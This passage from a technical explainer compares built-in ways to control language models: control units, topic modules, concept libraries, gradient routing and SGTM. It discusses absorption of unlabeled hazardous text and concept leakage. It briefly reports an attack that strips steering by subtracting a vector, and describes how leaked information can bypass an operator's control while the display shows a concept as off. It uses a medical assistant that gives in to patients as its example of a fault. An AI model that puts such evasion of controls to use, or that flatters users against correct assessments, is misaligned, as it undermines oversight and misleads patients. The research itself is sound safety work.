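When the medical assistant from the earlier example turns out to give in to its patients, its developer can write a new prompt or build a steering vector the same afternoon. But a built-in control is available only if someone chose it, or something close to it, before or during training. Even if built-in controls steer well, critics can object that developers don't know in advance everything they will want to change, that the labels used to sort the training data are incomplete, and that some capabilities depend on the same knowledge, so no labeling can separate them.

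Castillo and colleagues designed MANCELLE's control units to address the first objection. With a short, hand-picked list of signals, they write, a developer who later needs a different signal would have to "restart the whole training pipeline from scratch".

### Targets nobody foresaw

Of the three main designs, GRAM depends most on choosing the controls in advance, because each module corresponds to a subject chosen before pretraining. A developer could hedge by reserving modules for many subjects and leaving them all on until there is a reason to switch one off. In the test with up to 20 story topics, Roland and colleagues measured compute ratios of about 0.89–0.91 on topics the model was meant to keep and 0.65–0.74 on topics with their modules off. Isolation got slightly worse as the number of topics grew, which they attribute to each module having less text to learn from. Reserving modules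 also works only for subjects that have their own body of text. A behavior such as giving in to a user's objection doesn't, because it can happen in a conversation about anything.

Steerling's library is far broader, but it reflects the topics of the sampled documents. Madsen and colleagues collected about 1 million tags that occurred more than 15 times, but the library has only 33,732 concepts, so many specific ideas share an entry with similar ones. If a company's target isn't in the library, one of the roughly 100,000 unlabeled concepts might cover it, but someone would have to identify that concept first.

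MANCELLE has only 844 units, which together cover 7,208 SAE features, and half of the units contain five features or fewer. But an operator can combine units, and Castillo and colleagues want any target to be expressible as a mixture of them. For example, "tenancy law" doesn't need its own unit if the units for renting, contracts and courts together describe it well enough.

### From a sentence to control units

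The operator still has to find the right mixture. They can either compute it from 144 examples, which takes about as much preparation as building a steering vector, or start from a sentence such as "the text discusses the rights of tenants".

Software converts the sentence and each unit's written description into embeddings, which are lists of 768 numbers. It scores each unit by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the sentence's, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Almost all the scores are positive, so the software subtracts the median and rescales the results to run from −1 to 1. For example, if there were only four units, with scores of 0.6 for renting, 0.5 for contracts, 0.2 for cooking and 0.1 for sport, the median would be 0.35 and the rescaled values would be 1, 0.6, −0.6 and −1. Positive values push toward a unit and negative values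 push away from it.

A description is an imperfect guide to what a unit does to the text, so Castillo and colleagues train a correction. With r as the list of matched values and e as the sentence's embedding, the final setting is

g = tanh(r + Uσ(Ve))

The matrix V reduces the embedding to 32 numbers, the function σ maps each of them to a value between 0 and 1, and the matrix U expands them into one adjustment per unit. The tanh function keeps the adjustments between −1 and 1. U and V together contain only about 52,000 weights. The team trained them once on a separate set of concepts, to reproduce the settings computed from examples, and then used them for every new sentence.

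| How the units are set | Similarity to the setting from examples | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched descriptions | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Matched descriptions with correction | 0.41 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Examples | 1 (by definition) | 1.31 | 1.19 |

The similarities in the first two rows are for concepts the correction was not trained on. Matching alone steered fairly well, even though its similarity of 0.03 is close to what two unrelated settings would have. The correction greatly improved the fit but raised the concept score by only 0.04, and most of its benefit was better writing. Presumably many different mixtures can bring a subject into the text, so similarity to one good mixture is a poor measure of control.

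The concept scores are better evidence that MANCELLE can handle unforeseen targets, because the test concepts were new to it. However, those concepts came from SAE features, as MANCELLE's units do.

### What the lists leave out

MANCELLE's units are poorly suited to correcting the medical assistant's fault. When the team prepared the fine-tuning conversations, its software extracted features from each turn without the preceding messages. A unit can therefore record that a reply contains an apology or agrees with something, but not that the assistant has dropped a correct assessment because the patient objected. Turning down a unit for agreement would also make the assistant less willing to agree with patients who are right.

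A steering vector doesn't have this limitation, because it is built from hidden states computed after the model has read the whole exchange. The developer can compare conversations where the assistant stands firm with ones where it gives way. Model editing can target a single fact, such as the housing tribunal's move from Leeds to York, while none of the three built-in designs has a control that specific. Low-level habits may also lack a built-in control, because the team discarded SAE features that the reviewing model judged to be low-level.

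These gaps matter less than they might, because a developer who builds in some controls can still use post-hoc methods for the rest. An attack on MANCELLE removed up to 39% of its concept score by subtracting a vector from its hidden states, which shows that such vectors affect this model too. Choosing controls in advance only limits which behaviors get the stronger, built-in kind of control.

### Learning from unlabeled text

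Suppose a developer has correctly chosen virology as a subject to isolate, but a classifier finds only half of the virology papers. Data filtering would leave the other half in the training set, and the model would learn from it. Gradient routing can do better because of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that it happens in three steps:

1. Labeled virology text trains features in the reserved part of the network that are useful for virology in general.
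2. When an unlabeled virology paper comes up, those features are active and already predict much of it.
3. Little error remains, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model by trying to isolate children's stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories were unlabeled, their method removed more than filtering did, including after fine-tuning on 64 of the unwanted stories. The model also got worse at the other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of text they routed.

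DEMix, which gives each domain its own expert, failed the same test. If any forest stories were unlabeled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories. The forest expert had trained only on the labeled forest stories, while the other expert had trained on everything else, including the unlabeled ones. This fits the proposed explanation, since an expert that is switched off during unlabeled text can't absorb anything from it.

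Absorption would also explain why GRAM removed subjects so much better than filtering and LoRA branches when half the labels were missing (0.60 against 0.85, where lower is better). To get good general performance in that test, Roland and colleagues had to shrink the core to 95% of an ordinary model's MLP width and each of the four modules from 10% to 1.25%. They tested this network only with every module off, so it's unclear how well such small modules would work for a biosecurity lab that needs virology switched on.

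Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, varying the share of Spanish text that the labels caught and the share of English text wrongly labeled as Spanish. When the labels missed any Spanish text, SGTM generally removed more of the model's ability in Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was greatest when the labels caught 40–80% of the Spanish text. Models trained with SGTM were usually worse at English than those trained on filtered data, but the gap shrank as the labels got worse.

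Leakage is the share of the unlabeled text that still has an effect after deletion. In the largest model, it stayed at 2% or less even when 40% of the Spanish text had no labels, whereas with filtering it would be 100%.

### How far absorption can be trusted

The most direct evidence for absorption comes from the size of the training updates. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it text without any masking, and measured how strongly each text would change each part of the network. Spanish text mainly changed the part reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts. But the general-purpose part received updates of similar size from both languages. If only size mattered, that part should have learned more Spanish than it did. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters and leave that for future work. Roland and colleagues still describe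 absorption as a hypothesis and say they don't know whether direct investigation will support it.

Some of the tests were also easier than real labeling. In the GRAM test and SGTM's test on Spanish, the researchers artificially removed correct labels, so the unlabeled text probably closely resembled the labeled text. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, such as a virology discussion on a farming forum. SGTM's Wikipedia test used a real classifier's labels, and SGTM still compared well with filtering. But that test doesn't isolate absorption, because the researchers didn't vary how much biology the labels missed. Cloud and colleagues used 20 virology-related words to test more directly whether absorption reaches beyond the labels. They deleted the reserved neurons, repaired the model with general text, and retrained it on two documents about hazardous biology. The model's loss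 on such text was still 0.18 higher than at the start, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 words from the calculation reduced the 0.18 increase only to 0.17, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words.

Named concepts have no such safeguard. Steerling's labeling software limits how many concepts it assigns to a chunk of text, so it can omit concepts that are present. If it omits tenancy law, the concept loss penalizes the model for detecting that concept. The reconstruction loss then trains the unlabeled concepts to represent the subject, because the named concepts don't explain it. An operator who later turns down "tenancy law" could leave the unlabeled copy active. Steerling's independence loss discourages such copies, but in this case the reconstruction loss opposes it.

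### A score that carries more than its name

Concept leakage means that a concept's score carries information its name doesn't describe, which is different from the leakage that Shilov and colleagues measured. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing this concept affects the output exactly as the model's arithmetic predicts, but an operator who relied on the name would not expect the gender-related part of the effect.

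Leakage often starts with a list of concepts that is too short. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that when the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task, models tend to encode the missing information in those concepts' scores. Suppose the list for grading knee X-rays includes bone spurs but not narrowed joints. The model might learn to score a spur at 0.8 when the joint is narrowed and 0.95 when it isn't. Both scores seem to mean "probably a spur", but the next layer can use the difference to infer whether the joint is narrowed. When a radiologist confirms the spur and sets the score to 1, that information is lost, and the grade may get worse even though the correction was right.

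In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one group at a time. Accuracy rose steadily in models trained to limit leakage, but in a leakier type of model it dropped sharply partway through the replacements. Correcting only a few concepts in the leakier type could therefore make it less accurate than correcting none.

Leakage is also hard to notice, because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concept scores can leak. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test that compares the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 86%, its scores must contain information beyond the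 concepts. But the test doesn't work for models with a side channel, which can legitimately exceed that limit. Steerling has such a channel in its residual, and the best possible accuracy is unknown for ordinary text anyway.

A side channel reduces the pressure to leak by carrying information that the named concepts miss, but that information can then bypass the control. In the earlier example, tenancy law had a score of 0.8 and contributed 2.0 to the logit of "landlord". If the known head detects the subject only weakly, with a score of 0.3, the named concept contributes 0.75. The other 1.25 goes into the residual if the unlabeled concepts don't pick it up. Setting the concept to zero then removes only the 0.75, so the model can still write about landlords while the operator's display shows tenancy law as off.

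### Vaccines and weapons

This problem is harder for modules, because two capabilities can depend on the same facts. Cloud and colleagues observe that biological knowledge includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon. If developers removed only texts about weapons, a model might still work out the missing information from general biology, but removing all of biology would make the model useless to vaccine developers.

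They argue that gradient routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of capabilities than filtering can. In a footnote, they concede that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and they claim only a better trade-off. Roland and colleagues likewise say that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate capabilities that overlap enough.

Absorption may make this worse. The process that draws unlabeled virology into a module could also draw in harmless related knowledge, just as the number that Cloud and colleagues tied to "California" became linked to "Oregon". This might partly explain why removing biology with SGTM damaged knowledge of medicine and chemistry much more than filtering out biology articles did. A developer can counter this by labeling vaccine research as general text, which SGTM then learns with the reserved part off. But the public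 version would then also contain any knowledge common to vaccines and weapons.

GRAM puts all of virology into one module, and the developer decides which customers may use it. The developer then has to judge whom to trust rather than which facts are dangerous, and institutions have more practice at that. A doctor without special access still loses the harmless knowledge along with the dangerous. Cloud and colleagues suggest a less restrictive use, in which the module stays on and the developer monitors how active it is. High activity would show that a conversation draws on the sensitive subject, but not whether the user is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

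### Adding controls late

LoRA branches let the developer decide after pretraining what to add to a model, but not what to withhold from it. The developer can train a new adapter for a subject nobody had planned for, such as a hospital's internal procedures. But if the core model has already trained on the virology papers, training an adapter later can't produce a version without them. The score of 0.85 with half the labels missing illustrates this, since the unlabeled papers had gone into the core.

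Developers can postpone more decisions about controls by adding a short phase of steering practice. Guide Labs put Steerling's practice after pretraining, although the concepts still came from a library fixed beforehand. The practiced version of Pythia, an ordinary model, needed no library. Its training replies covered 14,917 concepts, each paired with about 27 instructions, and excluded the 100 test concepts. Its concept score of 1.61 shows that a model can learn, after pretraining, to follow requests for concepts it has never practiced. The replies needed no separate labeling because GPT-4.1-mini wrote each one around a given concept.

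For subjects and themes, this largely answers the objection about unforeseen targets. It doesn't cover concepts that describe only the surface form of a text, which the team left out. The practiced Pythia also lost more of its steering under attack than MANCELLE did. Practice doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so a developer who wants a version without virology still has to identify the virology papers before pretraining.
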